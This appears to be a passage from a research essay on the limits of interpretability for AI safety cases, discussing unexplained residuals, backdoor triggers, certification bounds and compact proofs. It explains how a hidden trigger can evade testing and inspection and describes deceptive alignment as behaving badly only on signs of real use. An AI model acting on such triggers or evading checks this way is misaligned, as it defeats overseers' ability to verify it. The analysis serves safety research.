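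Error nodes also have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace their influence on other nodes back any further. Suppose researchers built such a model for an invoice with the trigger phrase. They might see that "payee known" led to the approval and was active mainly because of an error node. They would know that something unexplained had affected the decision, but the model wouldn't connect it to the note.

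Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the computation runs through error nodes. Their completeness score is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more. Their replacement score follows whole paths from the prompt to the output and gives the share of influence that doesn't come from errors. For the same 18-layer model and the same 10 million features, four measures give very different impressions of the residual:

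| What the measure counts | Share unexplained |
|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | about 11.5% |
| Input to important nodes that comes from errors (completeness) | 20% |
| Influence on the output that comes from errors (replacement) | 39% |
| Test prompts with a different most likely word | about 50% |

The two middle rows differ mostly because the unexplained share accumulates with each step along a path. If 80 percent of the input is explained at every step and an average path has 2.3 steps, about 0.8^2.3, or 60 percent, of the influence should be explained from end to end, and the measured figure was 61 percent. Ordinary transcoders, which predict one layer each, had nearly the same completeness, 78 percent, but their average path had 3.7 steps. The same calculation gives 40 percent for them, and their measured replacement score was 37 percent.

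A local replacement model can also respond differently from the original network when researchers intervene on it. Ameisen and colleagues changed the same values in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. This matters for the first premise because the replacement model may reproduce an answer exactly and still be a poor guide to what the network would have done if something had been different.

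Frozen attention can hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their analysis showed that the model answered "B" because it drew on the part of the prompt next to the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because the attention patterns determined that.

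In a companion paper on the same model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, which they say is hard to quantify, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The successes were still substantial. For example, they found that the model often chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, and that changing this word changed the end of the line as predicted.

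### The cost of a readable graph

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so researchers remove the less influential nodes before they try to read it. This adds to the residual. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
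| 27 | 0.58 |

Someone who simulated the 27-node version would miss 42 percent of the important input on a single prompt. The final diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and often omit ones they consider boring. The explanation an assessor sees can therefore leave much more unexplained than the transcoder it came from.

### More recent figures

Some results from 2026 look considerably better, though on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but its transcoders explained only 70 to 80 percent of the variance. Anthropic's 18-layer transcoder had a smaller reconstruction error but a lower replacement score. Although the models and prompts were different, this is a further reason not to infer one measure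 from another.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a network with 0.6 billion weights chose the same next word as the original 98.7 percent of the time. This is far above the 50 percent that Ameisen and colleagues found, but they used varied text and left out the easy cases, while this test used sets of 50 prompts from the stages of one memory task. The higher figure may be more relevant to a safety case about a narrow use, but it can't be applied to a system that accepts any text.

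### Whether larger dictionaries help

Larger dictionaries do leave less unexplained, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for autoencoders of different sizes. As Shi and colleagues report it, the unexplained share of variance with w features is about

0.186 + 2.708 × w^(−0.317).

This comes to 31 percent with 16,384 features and 22 percent with about a million. The formula never goes below 18.6 percent, however many features researchers add. That floor is an extrapolation from one layer, with the number of active features held roughly constant, and nobody has proved that it exists. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little as dictionaries grew.

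Gao and colleagues had earlier found a similar floor and suggested that it might consist of unstructured noise. As evidence, they trained autoencoders on purely random data and found that larger dictionaries helped very little. Noise may well be part of the floor, but it would be unsafe to assume that it is all noise, because in Engels and colleagues' tests the nonlinear error, which barely shrank with dictionary size, caused a proportionate share of the damage to the network's predictions.

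Allowing more features to be active at once also reduces the nonlinear error, but it gives a person a longer list to read. A better method of choosing the active features helped less, cutting the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and leaving the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A different approach is to train the network itself to be simpler, which avoids having to describe a finished network so completely.

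Another drawback of large dictionaries is that their features are narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a broader one would otherwise cover. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B for words beginning with S that is inactive on "short" because a feature for that word supplies the information instead. Someone who interpreted the broader feature as "begins with S" would be nearly right but miss the exception. The exception doesn't show up in any error score because the autoencoder still reconstructs the activation well.

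### What remains

Part of the remaining error probably consists of rare features, because learning a feature that seldom occurs does little to reduce a dictionary's overall error. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested this with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. The autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would probably miss a backdoor trigger that hardly ever appears in such text.

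Some of what an autoencoder leaves unexplained may be features that don't lie along single straight directions. Some networks, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate piece by piece. Engels and colleagues also suspect that activations have a dense component, which no short list of features could capture, and that the autoencoder introduces some error of its own. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes in a large model.

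The error also varies greatly between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and they couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request.

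## Why a small unexplained part can still be dangerous

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the disguised request, the step that decided its answer was in the residual. The main objection to the argument from simulation is that this could happen in any network with a residual, even if the residual is small on average.

### What a clean simulation leaves open

Suppose that invoices reach the payment network from a fixed distribution. If the network does something harmful with an invoice, either the high-level model does the same thing or the two disagree about that invoice. It follows that

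P(network harmful) ≤ P(high-level model harmful) + P(the two disagree).

An assessor who works through the rule and finds no harmful decision has shown that the first term on the right is zero. The second term is unchanged, because simulating the rule, however carefully, can't reveal how often the network departs from it.

The inequality gives only an upper limit. Many disagreements are probably harmless, for example when the network refuses a good invoice because of an odd date. But an assessor who has only the rule can't tell which, and has to allow for all of them being harmful. The disagreement term can also be large in practice. Even the 98.7 percent agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* leaves 1.3 percent disagreement, and at that rate the payment network would depart from its rule 13,000 times in a million payments.

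Now suppose the payment network agrees with the rule on all of one million randomly drawn invoices. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in a million tests is (1 − p)^1,000,000. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in a million, so the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that. A rate of 3 in a million would still mean about 3,000 disagreements over a billion uses, which the tests don't rule out, though they give no evidence that there are that many.

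The claim about wrongful payments above £50,000, with its limit of one in ten thousand per year, is harder to support. If the company makes 100,000 payments a year and has no other safeguard, fewer than about one payment in a billion can be of this kind. By the same calculation, showing this would take about 3 billion tests without a disagreement.

These figures hold only if the tests and the real invoices come from the same distribution. If they differ but no invoice is more than 100 times as common in use as in the tests, the rate of disagreement in use is at most 100 times the rate in the tests, or 3 in 10,000 here. But if a phrase occurs in use and never in the tests, no multiple is large enough, and the tests set no limit on what the network does with that phrase.

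A hidden objective could easily depend on such a phrase. A fraudster who knows the trigger can write it on every invoice, so its frequency in last year's payments doesn't predict its frequency next year. A system that behaves badly only when it sees signs of real use responds, by definition, to something missing from the tests. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the alignment research organisation ARC, describes deceptive alignment this way and calls inputs with such signs "defection triggers".

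### One extra gate

Carefully chosen test inputs might do better than random ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, work out how many examples the best possible selection needs. They call a set of inputs with their correct outputs a certificate if any network of the allowed size that gets every example in the set right must also be right on every other input.

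The proof is a counting argument, which can be illustrated with invoices. Suppose the reference number has t bits, so there are 2^t possible references. For each reference, imagine a network that follows the rule on all other invoices but makes at least one mistake on invoices with that reference. No two of these 2^t faulty networks fail on the same invoice, because each invoice has only one reference. Each test can therefore expose at most one faulty network, so ruling them all out takes at least 2^t tests. For a reference of 12 characters, each with 32 possible values, t is 60, and at a million tests per second the testing would take about 36,500 years.

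This matters more because a faulty network can be almost the same size as a correct one, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show. They use circuits of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a set value. To detect the pattern 101, for example, a gate can give the first and third bits a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a threshold of 2. No other pattern of three bits reaches 2. The gate then feeds into the circuit's output with a weight large enough to override everything else. In any circuit with at least two layers, one extra gate is enough for a trigger of any length.

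They prove a similar result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Here the trigger needs one extra attention head (one unit of an attention layer) and six extra numbers in the residual stream. Four of the numbers help the head check whether each position matches the trigger, and the other two carry the result to the output.

The difficulty comes from the spare capacity. Some functions can be certified with a manageable number of examples if the circuit is known not to have the extra gate, but need exponentially many if it might have one. An assessor of a real network has to allow for far more spare capacity than one gate.

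Tolerating a few errors is of limited help. To guarantee that a circuit is wrong on fewer than one input in 2^20 (about one in a million), testers need at least 2^19 (524,288) examples, however well they choose them. Random testing needs about 3 million to reach the same limit with 95 percent confidence, so choosing examples carefully can't reduce the number very much. A looser tolerance, such as 1 percent, requires far fewer examples, but with 60-bit inputs it allows errors on more than 10^16 of them.

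Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for this problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, 150 for each of three number lengths. The networks saw the correct carries and intermediate sums during training. Each network then had to pass two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested the correct sum for each pair, along with every wrong sum that differed from it by one bit.

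On a larger set of new pairs, one of the networks for 8-bit numbers still made errors, as did 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers. The errors were extremely rare. Among the ten faulty networks for 10-bit numbers, the median was 5 errors in more than 3 million test cases, and no two networks failed on the same case. Ten examples would be enough to expose all ten networks if the tester knew where the errors were, but a tester drawing cases at random would need 3,010,601 of them, about 96 percent of the test set, for a 95 percent chance of doing so.

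Concentrating on the most likely errors helped somewhat. The researchers kept only the correct sums and those with an error in one of the three highest bits, which cut the 10-bit test set to a third of its size but retained 90 percent of the error locations. But one of the faulty 12-bit networks made no errors in the smaller test set.

The proofs concern only inputs and outputs. Anyone who could read the circuit diagram would see the extra gate, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to intermediate computations might help testers choose better inputs. Interchange interventions provide some of this access, but each uses only two invoices. If researchers swap only the units that the rule describes, a single test can expose at most two of the 2^t triggers. Reading the weights is a better way to find an extra gate, but it can also fail. ARC notes cryptographic results showing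 that, in certain networks, someone can plant behaviour that nobody can find efficiently, even with full access to the weights.

### Good matches that fail elsewhere

The counting argument covers every faulty network that could exist. Experiments on ordinary networks show a milder problem. Simplified versions of a network often match it well on familiar inputs but less well on unfamiliar ones.

Agreement on a single input is particularly weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers select because they seem to do a particular task. A circuit with only ten connections might match the network's answer exactly on one input but compute something quite different in general. A larger circuit could be much closer to the network overall but match it less well on that input.

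A circuit that matches the full network on average can also fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from the full network. The circuit for naming the recipient of a gift, a task Sutter and colleagues also used, failed to reproduce the network's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs, and these were ordinary examples of the task.

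In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how simplified models behave when the inputs change. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network had to find the most recent bracket still open, which it did in its second attention layer. The researchers simplified the values that this layer compares, sometimes keeping as few as four dimensions, and ran the simplified network alongside the original.

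With four dimensions, the two networks almost always made the same prediction on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified values recorded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar strings, but they lost finer detail that the original needed for unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in a network's values and still be essential in unusual cases.

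Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the layer draw only on the earlier bracket it had weighted most heavily. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. An assessor relying on a simplified description could miss the network's failures if the description does better than the network on new inputs, or miss its abilities if the description does worse.

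The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks that complete computer code. After training on Java, the simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. In one case, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement with the original on such words to 75 percent for Java and 61 percent for unfamiliar languages. The researchers found no noticeable gap on more deeply nested Java code. The networks were still small, and the simplified versions were compressed copies, not causal models that had passed interchange interventions.

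Causal testing seems to help with unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods of predicting when language models will answer correctly on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has computed the key variables of a causal description, and the other makes predictions from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that ignored which features had a causal role. This is good evidence that a faithful high-level model is more useful in new conditions than a compressed copy. It doesn't show that such a model would reveal a rare trigger, because a method can predict behavior on most new inputs well and still miss the effect of a phrase that none of them contains.

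### When the description works differently

A replacement model can also match a network's outputs by a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example with a network that computes the absolute value of each input. The network uses two units for each input, one for positive values and one for negative. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs to imitate this network, the transcoder learned features that matched these units almost exactly.

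Olah then made one input, with its first three values set to 1 and the rest to 0, account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer in one step, although the network processes the input like any other. Training penalises a transcoder for each active feature, so one memorised answer incurred a smaller penalty than three separate features.

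In this example, the description contains a mechanism that the network lacks. A safety assessor would worry more about a mechanism in the network that the description omits, but that could have the same cause, because the training rewards accurate outputs and short lists of features whether or not the mechanism is right. Olah presents the work as very preliminary but gives some grounds for optimism. Each transcoder has to match the network after a single step, which leaves much less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final answer. The memorised feature also disappeared when Olah penalised the transcoder for responding differently from the network to small changes in the input.

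Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used, have more freedom because one feature can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that produced the same behaviour. In the payment network, such a description might connect the note directly to the approval and leave out the step in which the note changed "payee known".

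Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy is any more interpretable model that stands in for the original. Suppose researchers search a proxy for "deception circuits" and find none. The original could still contain one, since the two models may compute the same outputs in different ways. The researchers can say only that they didn't find one in the proxy, and Barez and colleagues consider that far from a useful guarantee when safety is critical.

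One suggestion is to treat the proxy as a high-level model, test it against the original with interchange interventions, and perhaps train it to pass them. Another is to look for a theorem that limits how much the proxy's internal computations can differ from the original's when it reconstructs the original with a given accuracy. It is hard to estimate how much the missing information matters. Researchers build high-level models because they can't understand the network directly, so they have nothing readable to compare the model with.

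Even with a perfectly faithful description, researchers would still face the problem of proving that a network has no deceptive mechanism. They can show that it has one by finding it, but to show that it has none, they need good reason to think that they have looked everywhere and would have recognised such a mechanism. It isn't clear whether this means explaining 90 percent of the network, 99 percent or 99.99 percent, because a mechanism could lie in whatever remains. Interpretability is therefore more useful for detecting deceptive mechanisms than for ruling them out. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer them, and using both may catch flaws that either would miss alone.

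### Training is not an adversary

Much of this reasoning treats the network as if an enemy had designed it. A defender of the argument from simulation can reply that ordinary training only adjusts weights to improve the outputs, and that nothing in this process favors an obscure trigger or one that is hidden from inspectors.

ARC agrees that this is the main difference between deceptive alignment and a backdoor, a change someone deliberately makes to a network so that it misbehaves when its input contains a secret trigger. ARC still models the training process as an adversary, but acknowledges that an adversary without limits always wins and that any particular limit may be unrealistic. It thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. It finds a looser version much more plausible, because trained networks are already largely unreadable to the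 people who study them.

Nobody planted the errors in the transformers that judged sums. The errors were rare, differed from one network to the next, and went undetected in checks on many thousands of examples. But they were only mistakes, and don't show that training would produce a hidden objective. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open the possibility that training favours certain kinds of network, which could make certification easier in practice than their proofs suggest.

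Training can also make the surviving flaws rare without anyone intending it. ARC points out that if a deceptive system often behaved differently from a cooperative one during training, the training would remove the difference. For example, if a bad response occurs in one of every thousand training examples, a billion examples provide a million chances to correct it, but there is no chance to correct a response that never occurs in training. The flaws that remain are therefore likely to be ones that tests drawn from similar data would miss.

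The best argument for the defender is that developers have more information than the victim of a planted backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), in which ARC formalises the comparison, notes that developers have access to the whole training process, including the data. This may be enough to find a trigger even if the finished network obscures it. For the payment network, developers might search the training data for unusual phrases in the notes of invoices that the network learned to approve. According to the paper, defences that train a new network and compare it with the old one are less promising, because a similar learning process produced the flaw.

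It is therefore reasonable to think that a trained network is much less likely to have a well-hidden trigger than a network that an enemy designed. A safety case that relied on this would need an estimate of how much less likely, and the proofs and experiments here don't provide one.

### How much a residual can hold

Another reply is that a small enough unexplained part couldn't contain a deceptive objective. To deceive its developers for long, a system would have to plan, know how they test it, and keep track of what they believe, and the machinery for this should take up a noticeable part of the network.

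It is hard to say what counts as a small unexplained part. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability*, a December 2023 dialogue between researchers, includes a dispute about this. One participant suggested measuring an explanation by how well it predicts ordinary text, compared with a crude method based on the frequencies of words or word pairs. They roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 percent of its performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, the previous model. Everything that made GPT-4 more capable could then lie in the missing 2 percent. An explanation that recovered 90 percent might cover only things that were never a safety concern, such as basic grammar.

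One side of the dialogue replied that researchers may not need to explain anything like 99 percent. Much of the difference between the two models that matters for safety may come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and researchers could concentrate on those. Some of the missing performance may also be an artefact, because replacing one component with an explanation disturbs the rest of the network. The other side asked why anyone should assume this when the explanation might be wrong in an important way. The first side also conceded that a safety argument that lists all of a network's features to show that none is deceptive would probably need to cover about 99.9 percent.

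The dialogue also discusses a neuron that is active on French text. Networks have several such neurons, and they can't all do the same thing. Each probably does something more specific, and much of its usefulness may lie in the difference between its actual values and the values that the explanation "detects French" would predict. If so, the explained part of a component can be its least interesting part. The participants thought that a simple rule for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, would recover only about 10 to 20 percent of what those heads contribute.

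The residual may need to hold only a switch, not the complete deceptive mechanism this dispute is about. An example is the phrase in the note that makes the network treat a stranger as a known payee. The residual needs no information about accounts or auditors, because the explained part of the network carries out the rest of the behavior.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's constructions show how small a switch can be. In a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the six extra numbers would make up about 0.15 percent of each activation. The year-triggered models that wrote insecure code may contain something similar. They had to represent what a vulnerability looks like, but so does any model that is good at avoiding vulnerabilities. The flaw might be little more than a link between the year and that representation.

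In a general-purpose system, the explained part could contain many of the abilities that dangerous behaviour requires. Such a system needs to plan and to estimate what its users believe, and current systems can often recognise tests. An assessor might find all these abilities in the high-level model and reasonably accept each as legitimate. The unexplained part would then only have to connect them to a different goal. Even if a network's important abilities mostly belong to its regular structure, and explanations mostly miss many rare special cases, one of those cases might be a switch to that goal.

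The argument from size is therefore strongest for narrow systems. If the high-level model of the payment network includes no planning, and the residual is too small to contain any, the network probably has no objective that would lead it to adapt to a new safeguard, though it could still have a fixed trigger. For a general-purpose system, a small residual is weak evidence against either such an objective or a fixed trigger.

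Such a switch must still act on something, possibly a variable the assessor already understands, such as "payee known". To judge the danger, the assessor needs to know how far the residual can move such variables on the worst possible input. The assessor cannot tell this from the residual's average size.

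## Proving a bound with the unexplained part at its worst

An assessor can bound the effect of the unexplained part of a network without learning what that part is for. They assume it always does as much harm as its weights allow, then try to prove that the network still behaves acceptably. If the proof succeeds, it holds whether the unexplained part is noise, harmless detail or a trigger.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on very small transformers and calls the worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing and similar tests replace the unexplained parts of a network with random or average values, but pessimal ablation uses the values that make the result worst. The worst values can't hide a trigger the way an average over ordinary invoices can, because that average barely reflects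 the network's response to one rare phrase.

### The form of the theorem

Let M be the network, t an input, l the correct answer and f a rule that scores the network's output. The theorem states that

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

or in words, that the network's average score over a stated distribution of inputs is at least b. The proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates b from the network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that the program never returns a number above the true average, whatever weights it receives. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. A proof is compact if the program needs few operations. The time that researchers spend studying the network doesn't count.

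Because the argument covers all possible weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Suppose researchers wrongly believe that the payment network ignores the note, and design their program around this belief. The program must still allow for whatever the note could do, so b will be low, perhaps zero, but still a valid bound. Interchange intervention accuracy lacks this protection, since a flexible alignment map can inflate it.

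Two programs can always give a valid bound. One returns zero without using the network, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact average but takes far too long for most networks. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding a network could give a guarantee nearly as good as the second program's with much less computation.

### The largest of four numbers

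"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 transformers, each trained from a different random start to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP layers. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of them.

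The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the number 40 receives about 77 percent of the attention and 39 receives nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

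Anyone could simulate this description in seconds. To find out how much it could prove, the researchers wrote 102 versions of the program, which relied on it to different degrees. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | about 2²¹ |
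| Sub-cubic, with a simpler way of adding errors | 0.349 | about 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest limit on attention errors | 0.316 | about 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on how the last number directly affects the output | 0.0000034 | about 2²¹ |

The cubic proof is so named because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. The researchers prove that a network of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the simpler sequences contain only 40, 39 and one of the other two numbers. The program therefore checks at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, using the worst case for their order. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

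Proof saves much more computation on longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes. Proof has a real advantage over testing here, because no amount of testing could cover all 64²⁰ sequences.

The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and treat everything else as error. They need about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but their guarantee is much weaker, even though the networks are the same. The last proof in the table certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

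Part of the loss comes from assuming combinations that can't occur. A simple proof adds up the worst cases for each part of the network, even if no single input could produce them all. In the payment network, this would be like treating the payee as known in one part of the calculation and unknown in another. The better sub-cubic proof avoids some of these contradictions, which is why it guarantees 0.702 instead of 0.349.

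The guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

Even the cubic guarantee would be too weak to rule out a trigger. It leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, and a trigger could be among them, although the average network gets only about 13,000 sequences wrong. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross said that researchers could use the same proof strategies to show that no bad input exists, since the proofs already deal with inputs case by case, but he warned that the bounds might be much worse.

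### Why the bound collapses

Suppose the payment network gives every invoice a score and approves those that score above zero. For an invoice from one unknown payee, the explained part of the network contributes −0.5. The unexplained part consists of 100 small contributions, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, most of the contributions cancel, and their total is typically about ±0.1 (√100 × 0.01). The chance that it reaches +0.5 is less than one in three million. But if all 100 contributions are positive, they total +1, which raises the score to +0.5, and the network approves the invoice. A proof that uses only the size of the contributions has to allow for this case, so it can't guarantee that the network will refuse the invoice.

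A safety assessor can reasonably assume the worst about the unexplained part of a network, because a trigger could work by making many small effects add up in the same direction. But a harmless network then gets the same poor guarantee as one with a trigger.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several components. Suppose an error of 0.01 passes through ten layers. Each layer normally leaves it about the same size, but could triple it if it pointed in the worst direction. The final error is probably still about 0.01, but the worst case is 0.01 × 3¹⁰, or about 590. It may be that no input produces such an error, but the proof has to allow for it unless researchers can show this with reasonable effort.

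Gross and colleagues give figures for one of their networks, which calculates attention scores by multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). They separated the main patterns in these matrices from a remainder that looked like noise, and asked how much the remainder could change one number's score relative to another's. For comparison, the scores of neighbouring numbers such as 39 and 40 differ by about 7.

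| How the researchers estimated the largest change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Use their best method that avoids the full multiplication | 5.67 |
| Multiply the remainders, then use a general limit based on the size of the product | 10.7 |
| Apply the same kind of limit to each remainder and multiply the limits | 43 |
| Work through the remainders one at a time, as cheaply as possible | 97 |
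| Multiply cruder measures of each remainder's size | 2,732 |

The real change is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring numbers. A change of 97 could make the network rank a number above one that is 13 larger, and a change of 2,732 is more than the difference between 0 and 63. Proofs that used the method behind 5.67 guaranteed an accuracy of 0.675, slightly below the 0.702 in the table of proofs. With the method behind 97, the guarantee fell to 0.316.

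In a network this small, the researchers could simply multiply the matrices. Larger networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, and Gross told Filan that checking every way these steps might interact takes about as much work as running every input.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up. If so, better proof search wouldn't help, because no compact proof would exist. In the interview, Gross was more hopeful and said he had met no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He thought developers might train a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. They couldn't do this with noise from parts of the network that do useful work on something else, and would have to arrange those parts so that they provably don't interfere.

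### Larger networks

Later work extended compact proofs to networks with a non-linear layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how such a layer helps a network do clock-like arithmetic. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which its correct answer beats the alternatives. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is large enough to absorb that difference, the real network must also be right.

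This method guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as brute force. The speedup matters little because there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had offered conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither explanation gave a useful guarantee. A proof can therefore give researchers a reason to prefer one explanation when ordinary tests can't distinguish between them. But failing to get a good guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the proven bound may be too loose.

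Proving a useful bound is much harder for language models. In 2025, Gross was working with crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that read all of a network's layers at once. He expected that any guarantee for a language model would almost certainly be empty unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were examples in the data. His team planned to use the size of the error terms to find unexplained interactions between features, without completing the proof.

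By 2026, researchers had proved narrower claims about larger networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides guarantees for circuits, and Ladner and Althoff (2026) report that this work used vision models. Their paper, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the first worst-case guarantees for the autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models. They worked mainly on GPT-2 but also verified larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights.

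They ask how far an autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it describes when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms:

1. For each word, they take the numerical codes of its synonyms and everything in between, which gives a continuous set of possible inputs.
2. They estimate the range of values that these inputs produce at a given layer.
3. A verification program proves an upper limit on the error over that whole range.
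4. A separate search looks for the largest error it can actually produce. The true worst case lies between the two figures.

In GPT-2, the worst-case error was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. A loose bound can't fully explain the growth, because the errors found by the search grew too. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce the range of possible errors lowered the proved limit by about 90 percent. Even then, the researchers could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after a change of wording. The description isn't the only cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases.

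These guarantees cover one layer and inputs close to one sentence. When Ladner and Althoff carry the range of possible values through a whole network, it becomes too wide to prove much about faithfulness, which is the compounding problem again. They propose verifying each block of layers separately, then showing that every possible output of one block falls within the range verified for the next. The ranges they can handle are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. Ordinary verification has a similar limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

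### Typical errors instead of the worst

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might make progress by estimating typical errors instead of assuming the worst. ARC has developed this idea as "heuristic arguments" and now usually calls the results mechanistic estimates. Like a proof, a mechanistic estimate is derived from the network's weights, not from a sample of its outputs. But it treats unexplained quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 100 small contributions in the payment network, this would give a typical total of 0.1, which implies that the network will almost certainly refuse the stranger. In Gross and colleagues' version, researchers would prove what they can about the parts with a clear structure and use estimates only for the rest.

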